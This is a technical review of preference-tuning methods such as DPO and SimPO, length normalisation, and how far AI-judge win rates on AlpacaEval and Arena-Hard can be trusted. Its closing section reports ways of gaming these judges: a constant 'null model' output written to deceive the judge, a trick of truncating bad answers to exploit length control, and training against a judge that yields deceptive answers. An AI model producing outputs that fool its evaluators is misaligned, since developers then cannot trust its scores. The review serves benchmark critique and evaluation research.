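N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. On Llama, it also kept the probability of the chosen responses roughly at its original level during training, so a higher win rate doesn't require a large fall in that probability. N-DPO normalises the DPO loss by length as well, but adding the penalty improved win rates more than length normalisation alone.

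The other two methods show that keeping the chosen response's probability from falling isn't enough to ensure a good win rate either. DPOP did not raise win rates above their level before preference tuning, and in some cases lowered them. Adding the supervised term gave a win rate of 4.1% on Llama, which is so low that something else may have gone wrong in that run, but it also did worse than DPO on the other two models.

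Im and colleagues found one reason why the probability of a preferred answer can fall sharply even as the model's answers improve. In the DPO run on Llama, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but in a typical response the token that fell most dropped by about 10 nats. That one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable, even if the model would still write most of the rest. The response's total log-probability therefore doesn't distinguish between a model that has dropped one awkward word and one that has changed its answer.

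### Finding out where the probability went

Shi and colleagues suggest watching the model's ten most likely next tokens. In their DPO and IPO runs, probability at first spread more evenly over these tokens as chosen responses became less probable. Later it became more concentrated again, often at about the time the win probability peaked. With a third loss, the spread kept widening while the ten tokens' combined share shrank, which made the text more random. A developer could treat either the renewed concentration or the shrinking share as a sign to stop training.

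These signals measure how spread out the probability is, regardless of what the tokens mean. In the "No" over "Never" example, the leading answer switches from "No" to "Yes", but the entropy, a standard measure of spread, rises only from 0.92 to 0.95 bits. A developer who didn't read the answers would miss the reversal.

A fall in the chosen response's probability therefore doesn't show whether tuning has made a model better or worse. It is a good reason to sample answers and check what has replaced the old ones, as Razin and colleagues did by counting refusals. This check is most urgent when the two responses in a pair are nearly alike and a change of meaning would be dangerous. It is still needed when the chosen response's probability is steady. In Yuan's experiment, the probability of the chosen responses barely changed, but accuracy on the label task fell by 30 points.

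## Experiments on correcting for length in the implicit reward

Developers disagree about whether to normalise the implicit reward for length. Ordinary DPO sums log-ratios over the whole response, while N-DPO and SimPO both normalise for length, and several recent models were trained with averaged log-ratios.

### How length enters each score

Summed log-probabilities penalise long answers. A summed log-ratio subtracts the reference model's score, which has the same penalty, so the penalties largely cancel. The remaining difference grows in size with length, but it can be positive or negative.

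Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 nats in a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected response of 100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's implicit rewards are 1.0 and 0.5. The margin is +0.5, so the pair counts as correct, but only because the chosen response is longer. If every token had lost 0.05 nats instead, the margin would be −0.5. Dividing each reward by the number of tokens in the response makes the two rewards equal in both cases.

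Averaging also changes each token's weight in the gradient. In DPO, every token in a pair has a weight of the same size, so the longer response has more total weight. Averaging divides each token's weight by the length of its response, so a token in the 100-token response counts twice as much as one in the 200-token response.

This doesn't make the policy indifferent to length. DPO's derivation produces a sum, and replacing it with an average changes which policy is ideal. Solving the averaged log-ratio for the policy gives

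$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) - c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $c(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers whose reward is 0.1 above $c(x)$, with $\beta$ at 5. The one with 100 tokens gains 2 nats and becomes about 7 times as probable, while the one with 200 tokens gains 4 nats and becomes about 55 times as probable. Long answers below the threshold lose more probability than short ones with the same reward. Averaging takes length out of the reward and puts it back into the policy.

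### The case for averaging

Meng and colleagues argue for the average log-probability because it resembles what guides a model when it generates text. Beam search, which builds several candidate answers at once, commonly ranks them by this average, which is also used to rank the options in many multiple-choice tests. But a chat model usually samples its answer token by token, so its chance of producing a particular answer corresponds to the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

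Chen and colleagues point to the same problem when they object that it is unclear how to sample from a length-normalised distribution. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that a normalised probability is no longer strictly a probability. This is a good reason to be cautious about treating per-token ranking accuracy as a description of what users will see. It matters less for SimPO as a training method, because a model trained on averages still generates its answers by ordinary sampling.

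Meng and colleagues have a stronger argument against summed log-probabilities without a reference model. Suppose a model's log-probability averages −1.2 nats per token. A chosen response of 200 tokens then starts 120 nats behind a rejected response of 100 tokens. If the lengths are swapped, the chosen response starts 120 nats ahead and the pair has almost no weight in training. Nearly all the learning therefore comes from pairs in which the longer response was chosen, and the model can fit those by making long text more probable.

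### What SimPO's experiments compared

To test this, Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's length normalisation in one run and its target margin in another. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for a Mistral-7B model they fine-tuned themselves and for the released instruction-tuned version.

| Training | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% |
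| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Removing normalisation did much more damage than removing the margin, and the models trained without normalisation wrote long, repetitive text. The unnormalised model also had a negative average-reward margin on training pairs whose chosen response was shorter, as expected from the argument about starting positions.

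However, this tests averaging only without a reference model. DPO also uses sums, and it did better than unnormalised SimPO on both models. The result is strong evidence against using summed log-probabilities as a reward, but it doesn't show whether averaging the log-ratios would improve DPO.

Meng and colleagues then measured how closely average log-probability followed length on held-out responses. The rank correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. The fine-tuned starting model's correlation was similar to full SimPO's, so full SimPO roughly preserved the relationship while the other two methods strengthened it. DPO's intermediate correlation suggests that its reference model only partly corrects for length.

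Meng and colleagues found that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, or slightly shorter. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average lengths on AlpacaEval 2 differed by less than 1%, and both tuned models wrote shorter answers than the model they started from. The correlation describes how a model scores text it is given, and is a poor guide to how long its own answers will be.

SimPO's reward always agrees with average log-likelihood, whereas Meng and colleagues found that DPO's reward disagreed with it on almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. This finding doesn't show whether DPO's reward or average log-likelihood is closer to the quality of the model's answers.

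The same problem affects their claim that SimPO has higher "reward accuracy" than DPO on held-out pairs. They scored the DPO model by its summed log-ratio and the SimPO model by its average log-probability, so the two percentages measure different things. The baselines also differ, because every DPO margin is zero before training, while average log-probability already ranks some pairs correctly. A fair comparison would score both tuned models in both ways.

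### Penalising extra length

Other researchers kept DPO's log-ratios and tried to correct for length separately. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. The preferred responses were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet the DPO models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers.

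Their remedy starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ for every token. Repeating DPO's derivation with the reward $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

The extra terms give the longer response an initial advantage. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 and a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer, this advantage is 1, and the pair's initial weight in training falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns less from preferences that length could explain and more from preferences for the shorter response.

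The penalised models wrote answers much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned starting model. GPT-4 compared the answers with the preferred responses in the datasets, and the penalty made no significant difference to the win rate on either task. Keeping the same win rate with shorter answers is a good result because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers more highly.

Park and colleagues also report a larger benefit, of close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, when comparing models whose answers are equally long. To match the lengths, they compared penalised models trained with a small $\beta$ to ordinary DPO models trained with $\beta$ at 0.5. With $\beta$ that high, an ordinary DPO model writes short answers partly because it stays close to the reference model. The penalised models moved further from the reference model and won more often, which shows that a model can improve without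 writing much longer answers. But the comparison overstates what a developer would gain by adding the penalty alone.

Meng and colleagues later tested the same method on four models. Its length-controlled win rates differed from DPO's by −0.6 to +2.3 points, far less than one might expect from the figures for matched lengths.

In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues found that the penalty did not prevent the later fall in win rate. Pythia-2.8B still improved and then got worse as KL divergence grew, although the curve changed shape. The penalty targets only length, so a model can still exploit other features. The penalised model had higher win rates after a correction for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO over part of the KL range. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the penalty may even make over-optimisation worse.

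They also measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward length alone could explain. For answers sampled from each tuned model, they fitted

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the fitted gain per token and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length doesn't explain. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two. For every size, it explained more when the model had stayed closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on simple features such as length.

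Part of this relationship is automatic, because a model's own answers have positive log-ratios on average, and these add up over more tokens in a longer answer. This could contribute to the difference between sizes, since the smallest model moved furthest from its reference. But it can't easily explain why length mattered more in models that had moved less, where the automatic part should be weaker.

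### Discounting the extra tokens

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, a different team from the one behind RM-Bench, proposed LD-DPO. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter response and discounts the rest:

$$\log \hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le \ell} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t > \ell} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

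Here $\ell$ is the shorter response's length and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores the extra tokens. In the example where every token gained 0.05 nats, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 for both the policy and the reference model would cut the misleading margin from 0.5 to 0.25.

Their explanation for DPO's long answers is doubtful. They differentiate the loss with respect to each response's probability and find that the derivative for the chosen response is larger by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which is very large when the chosen response is much longer. But derivatives with respect to tiny probabilities tend to be large. With respect to the log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal in size, so the ratio doesn't show that training favours the chosen response. A simpler explanation is that a longer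 response contributes more tokens to the update.

The method can work even if the explanation is wrong. Liu, Bai and colleagues trained Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on UltraFeedback, starting from both base and chat versions. LD-DPO's answers were 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and scored higher on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The finding on length is more secure than the one on quality, because they tried ten values of $\alpha$ for LD-DPO but describe general settings for the competing methods, so some of its lead in quality may come from the extra tuning. They also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO, which agrees with the size effect Rafailov and colleagues observed.

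### Why averaging needs a new β

Averaging over tokens has recently become a common correction. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalised losses, including a version of DPO, for a released set of models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used length-normalised DPO with $\beta$ at 5 for seven of its eight models and at 0.5 for the other. Standard DPO sums over tokens and so isn't length-normalised, though the paper calls the DPO objective "inherently length-normalized".

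A $\beta$ of 5 has different units from DPO's usual 0.1 because it multiplies a log-ratio that has been divided by the number of tokens. This division makes the log-ratio much smaller, so $\beta$ has to grow to keep the reward on the same scale. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) choose the new value by multiplying the old one by a typical answer length in the training data. If that length were 200 tokens, their $\beta$ of 0.05 for the summed log-ratio would become 10.

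The conversion is exact at only one length. A summed $\beta$ of 0.1 and an averaged $\beta$ of 5 have the same effect when both answers have 50 tokens. By the measure of demand used earlier, summed DPO has almost no further effect once the log-ratios differ by 50 nats, however long the answers are. Averaged DPO continues to increase the difference until it reaches about 1 nat per token, which is 10,000 nats for answers of 10,000 tokens. On long reasoning, averaged DPO therefore allows much larger changes in a whole answer's probability than summed DPO encourages.

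### Longer answers after averaged training

In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) applied averaged DPO to a one-billion-parameter mathematics model of the same name. After training the model to imitate a larger model's solutions, they ran 140 steps of DPO with averaged log-ratios and $\beta = 5$. Qwen3-32B generated the chosen responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected ones, both with written-out reasoning. The team averaged the log-ratios so that the preference signal would not favour shorter or longer responses.

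Even so, answers became 19% to 59% longer on all seven benchmarks. The effect on accuracy depended on the context limit. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at limits of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, along with average answer lengths at the larger limit.

| Benchmark | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Change at 64k | Change at 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 27,725 | 35,506 | +3.4 | +7.7 |
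| AIME 2026 | 24,219 | 32,800 | +1.9 | +9.5 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 35,037 | 42,709 | +5.7 | +9.4 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 37,825 | 44,842 | −2.3 | +7.7 |
| APEX Shortlist | 50,485 | 59,860 | −1.5 | +9.2 |
| BeyondAIME | 39,323 | 49,517 | −4.9 | +6.6 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 40,908 | 65,128 | −4.7 | +4.2 |

DPO seems to have harmed the model on four of the seven benchmarks at the smaller limit of 64,000 tokens, but it helped on all seven at the larger limit. This is probably because many of the longer answers were cut off at the smaller limit before reaching a result. A team that tested only at that limit could easily have discarded a useful training stage.

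However, the better scores didn't require the extra length. The next stage, reinforcement learning with a limit of 61,440 tokens per answer, made answers 35% to 48% shorter. Accuracy at the larger limit stayed within 3 points of its level after DPO on every benchmark.

Limite's developers report no run with summed log-ratios, so we can't tell whether averaging limited the growth in length or added to it. Growth is consistent with the formula for the ideal policy, in which a longer answer gains more probability than a shorter one with the same above-threshold reward. The style of Qwen3-32B's responses may also have contributed. Averaging in the loss doesn't guarantee that answers will stay the same length.

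### Comparisons with similar tuning

SimPO's large lead over DPO in the original experiments has proved hard to reproduce under equal tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight preference-tuning methods with the same search, over at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4o judged the DPO model's output better than the dataset's summary in 91.2% of cases, and the SimPO model's in 91.6%. With Llama 3.1 8B, DPO won 19.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and SimPO won 21.5%, each plus or minus about 2 points. Meng and colleagues had found SimPO 7.5 points ahead on the same benchmark with the closely related Llama 3 8B.

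For the 8-billion-parameter model, it mattered more whether the loss compared the two responses in a pair. Losses that do, including DPO and SimPO, did better than losses that push each response up or down independently. DPO and SimPO scored similarly, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length normalisation, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin. One change could have raised SimPO's score while another lowered it.

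The experiments by Khorasani and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of normalisation. Their training data record how strongly raters preferred the chosen response, and their losses require a larger margin for stronger preferences. Some versions also learn a scale for each prompt, which makes the loss more or less sensitive around that margin. The table compares each version with ordinary DPO, all trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It shows how often Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the version's answer higher than DPO's on 800 prompts.

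| | Summed log-ratios | Averaged log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Same scale for every prompt | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| Learned scale for each prompt | 55.8% | 65.3% |

The top row changes only the normalisation and the $\beta$ that goes with it. Averaging gained about 2 points in that row and about 4 on a separate set of 400 prompts. Both gains could be due to chance, because each version was trained only once and the 95% interval for the summed version on 800 prompts is almost 7 points wide.

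Averaging seems to help much more when combined with the learned scale. Khorasani and colleagues suggest this is because, with summed log-ratios, the method that learns the scale can treat prompts whose answers vary more in length as noisier, even when the preferences are equally clear. They prove that this can happen in a simplified case and that averaging removes it. The comparison in the bottom row is confounded, though, because the summed version used a scale taken from a 1-billion-parameter model.

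Even the ranking of DPO and SimPO depended on the measure. In the same experiments, Skywork-Reward-V2 preferred SimPO's answers to DPO's on 58.9% of the 800 prompts. SimPO's answers were 3% shorter on average, so length can't explain the preference. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate, at 16.4% to SimPO's 15.3%. The AlpacaEval difference is small, and Khorasani and colleagues didn't tune every method exhaustively. But a developer who looked only at the reward model would have chosen SimPO over DPO, which the AlpacaEval result gives no reason to do.

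## Win rates from AI judges tested against people and against tricks

Zhang and Ranganath prove that only win rates respect preference data, but their proof takes the judge's preferences as given, so it can't settle whether AlpacaEval or the reward model gave the correct result for DPO and SimPO. In practice the judge is usually another language model, so a win rate is only as good as that model's judgments and the way a benchmark combines them.

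### How a benchmark turns verdicts into a percentage

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each prompt, the judge receives the tuned model's answer and the baseline's answer in random order and outputs the probability that the tuned model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline changes a win rate of 30% to 70%.

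Averaging the judge's probabilities and counting wins can give different win rates. If the judge gives a model probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of beating its opponent on three prompts, the average is 60%, but the model has won two of the three comparisons, or 67%.

Arena-Hard uses a different procedure, described in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024). The judge first writes its own answer to the question, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It does this twice for each of the 500 questions, with the order of the answers swapped, and a Bradley-Terry fit combines the 1,000 verdicts into a score. Some researchers simplify this last step, as in *SP^2DPO* (2026), which computes a plain win rate and counts a tie as half a win.

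When Feuer and colleagues varied these choices for a single judge, the baseline and the judge's instructions affected the results most. Replacing Arena-Hard's carefully selected questions with ones from forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the ranking of models, which suggests that the subject of the question has only a modest effect on the judge's verdicts.

### A ranking that depends on the form of win rate

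Results from Meng and colleagues show how much the form of win rate can matter. The table compares three ways of tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) trains on summed log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a supervised term.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
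| DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% | 16.3% | 1,808 characters |
| CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% | 22.6% | 3,245 characters |
| SimPO | 34.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% | 2,193 characters |

CPO beats DPO on raw win rate and on Arena-Hard, but loses on length-controlled win rate. CPO's answers are about 50% longer than SimPO's and 80% longer than DPO's. Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour long answers, since the version they used has no length penalty.

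CPO's lead on Arena-Hard is well outside the margin of error. DPO's length-controlled lead of 3 points is less certain, because each raw win rate has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The safest conclusion is that CPO's advantage disappears after controlling for length. DPO beat CPO on all three measures with the other three starting models, so the reversal occurred only with the model where the difference in length was largest.

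A smaller difference in length can also change a conclusion. In a later experiment, Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to label the preference pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO and SimPO then each had a raw win rate of 47.5%. But SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and its length-controlled win rate was 53.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO.

### Length control step by step

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

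$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage or disadvantage. In the second term, $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference, and $\phi$ is how much length helps the model. The tanh function levels off, so an already long answer gains little from becoming longer. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is how hard prompt $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty matters for the model.

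The second step sets $\Delta$ to zero for every prompt, which removes the length term, and averages the predicted probabilities. Suppose $\theta$ is −0.5, $\phi$ is 1 and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the predicted win rate is 56%. Removing the length term lowers the predicted win rate to 38%.

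Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking models to be brief or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 23% to 64% under these instructions, while its length-controlled rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when asked for detail instead of brevity, although some of this gain may be deserved, since a brief answer can leave out something useful.

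The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison used 38 models, and the bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the gain is promising but not firmly established. A correlation across a whole leaderboard is also limited evidence about preference tuning, because models of very different ability are easy to rank, and developers usually need to compare two versions of the same model.

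The regression can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model writes more when it has more to say, its longer answers win more often for a good reason, but $\phi$ absorbs that advantage and the correction removes it. A length-controlled win rate therefore estimates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length, and users may still prefer the longer answers it actually writes.

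### Models that never write short answers

The estimate also depends on having answers of different lengths to compare. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data can't be used to estimate how well it would do at the baseline's length. This is called a failure of positivity in causal inference, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for it.

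For example, suppose that all of a model's answers are so long that the tanh term is always 0.9, and that the model wins 60% of comparisons. The log-odds of winning are 0.41, so the regression needs $\theta + 0.9\phi = 0.41$. Ignoring the prompt term, two very different explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | $\theta$ | $\phi$ | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
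| Better answers, length irrelevant | 0.41 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Worse answers, helped by length | −0.49 | 1 | 60% | 38% |

In such cases, a penalty that Dubois and colleagues placed on large values of $\phi$ decides between them. They added it to block a trick in which a developer cuts the model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. With this trick, a GPT-4 model with a raw win rate of 3.7% got a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. But when length and quality can't be separated in the data, the penalty shrinks $\phi$ towards zero and the regression attributes the benefit of length to the model, so a model that is always verbose will probably score too high.

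D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that this happened in one of their experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, which made the model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, compared with 5.1 for another of their models whose answers grew by only 520 characters. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, the second model improved more, with a best gain of 7.7 points compared with 2.5 for the first.

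They didn't check how many of the long-winded model's answers were as short as the baseline's, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Alternatively, the model may have learned to write like GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges recognise and favour their own writing, perhaps because the text is familiar to them.

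The same doubt applies to CPO. Its answers averaged 3,245 characters, compared with about 2,050 for the baseline. If few of its answers were as short as the baseline's, even its length-controlled win rate of 23.8% may be too high. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking each model for some shorter and some longer answers, which would give the regression the comparisons it lacks.

### What judges reward besides length

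Feuer and colleagues asked the Arena-Hard judge to rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Across models, style scores correlated at 0.999 with overall scores, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdicts, because each judge gave all the ratings itself and a good overall impression of an answer could have raised its style score.

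Altering the answers gives better evidence. The team took the top-scoring model's answers and introduced one kind of fault at a time into all of them. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by only 13%, while shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63% and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite even, because one wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact and sarcasm affects every sentence. But a developer who cares about accuracy would want a wrong fact in each answer to lower the score by more than 13%.

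The team then measured how DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs changed three fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. They compared Arena-Hard scores with averages over 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. The table shows the changes, in points.

| Fine-tuning data before DPO | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
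| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The Arena-Hard score rose every time, more than doubling for Magpie, while world knowledge always fell slightly. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. That is too strong for safety, which improved in all three cases and improved most where the Arena-Hard score improved most. But the results do show that a model can win many more comparisons while scoring slightly lower on knowledge.

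Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores, which come from an AI judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human ratings, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests that have known answers. The human ratings had correlations of only 0.68 and 0.65 with those collections. Weak agreement with such tests therefore doesn't show that AI judges get human preferences wrong, because people and AI judges both reward qualities that the tests don't measure.

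### How often judges agree with people

The usual argument for AI judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that well-prompted judges reach or exceed that level on subjective tasks.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces figures from AlpacaEval's developers that support this but also show its limits. On about 650 examples with four human ratings each, GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for individual people. GPT-4's verdicts varied less than people's but were systematically biased. People's bias is zero by definition, because their majority sets the standard. Averaging over 805 prompts removes much of the random variation but none of the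 bias. An AI judge can therefore be more accurate than one person on a single comparison and still produce a less accurate win rate than a large group of people would.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with each other. But the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. A judge like this could rank two models correctly and still exaggerate the difference between them.

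The largest recent audit is by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, who tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. On expert preferences from MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, close to the figure of just over 80% that earlier researchers had reported in 2023. Norman and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

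$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges scored 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues infer from the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48 that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. Chance can't explain most of that gap, because 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78 if chance agreement is one third, as they assume. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement with ties included. The judges seem to do well when experts have a clear preference and poorly when they don't, which matters for preference tuning because closely related models often tie.

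Newer judges have improved much more at recognising correct answers than at predicting preferences. The table gives kappa for five of the judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Released | Expert preferences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
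| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

A likely reason is that experts disagree about preferences, which limits how well any judge can predict them. Because judges have improved on correct answers, Feuer and colleagues' finding about wrong facts, which came from 2024 judges, may apply less to the best current ones, but Norman and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment.

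Some judges still favour an answer because of where it appears. Qwen 3 8B picked the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Swapping the order reveals this bias, and averaging the two verdicts cancels much of it. Rerunning a judge can't reveal it, because Qwen gave almost the same verdicts every time it repeated the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, but the much newer GPT-5.4 picked one position about 58% of the time.

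The same audit found little sign of length bias. The correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was surprisingly low, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. People chose the longer answer 64% of the time in the AlpacaEval data, so a judge that agrees with people should usually show some preference for length. Norman and colleagues used only one set of judging instructions and caution against assuming that the problem is solved.

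Votes collected in 2026 also suggest that AI judges and people still have similar preferences. *RSI Arena* (2026) compared ten models' ratings from human voters with their benchmark scores. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench and 0.85 for Arena-Hard, which both use AI judges, but only 0.10 for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The voters also tended to favour longer answers, lists and bold text. Ten models is a small sample, but the result fits the earlier pattern, in which win rates from AI judges track human preferences more closely than they track model ability.

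### Correcting for style

Newer versions of Arena-Hard can adjust for formatting as well as length, by adding features such as headings to the Bradley-Terry fit. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), length control on Arena-Hard-v2 lowered one Qwen3-4B model's score from 20.4 to 17.3. Two AI judges in the study gave very different scores but ranked four training methods in the same order.

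But style-controlled scores can be hard to reproduce. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that the official program estimates the effect of style from whichever models' verdicts are stored on the user's computer, so the same answers can get different scores on different computers.

| Model | Public leaderboard, style-controlled | Local run, style-controlled | Local run, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
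| QwQ-32B | 43.5 | 35.6 | 38.1 |

Both style-controlled scores fell by 7.9 points in the local run, so the gap between the two models stayed at 14.5 points. But comparing a new model's local score with a score copied from the leaderboard could mislead. AlpacaEval avoids this problem by fitting each model separately and keeping the prompt difficulties fixed, so that adding a model doesn't change the others' scores.

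Developers can also test a judge for style bias directly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes 50 pairs in which both answers have the same content, but one is formatted and the other is plain prose. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which separates a preference for formatting from a preference for position.

### Answers that fool the judge

None of these corrections protects against answers that exploit the judge. Zheng and colleagues built a "null model" that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. People would never prefer this text to a real answer, but it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

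Length control made the result worse, raising the null model's win rate by almost 10 points from a raw 76.9%. The model's text was short, and the regression adjusted the win rate upward to offset the presumed disadvantage of being short.

Zheng and colleagues designed their text to deceive the judge, and constant answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of the time. An honest developer wouldn't submit a model designed to deceive, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training against a judge can produce deceptive answers without anyone intending it.

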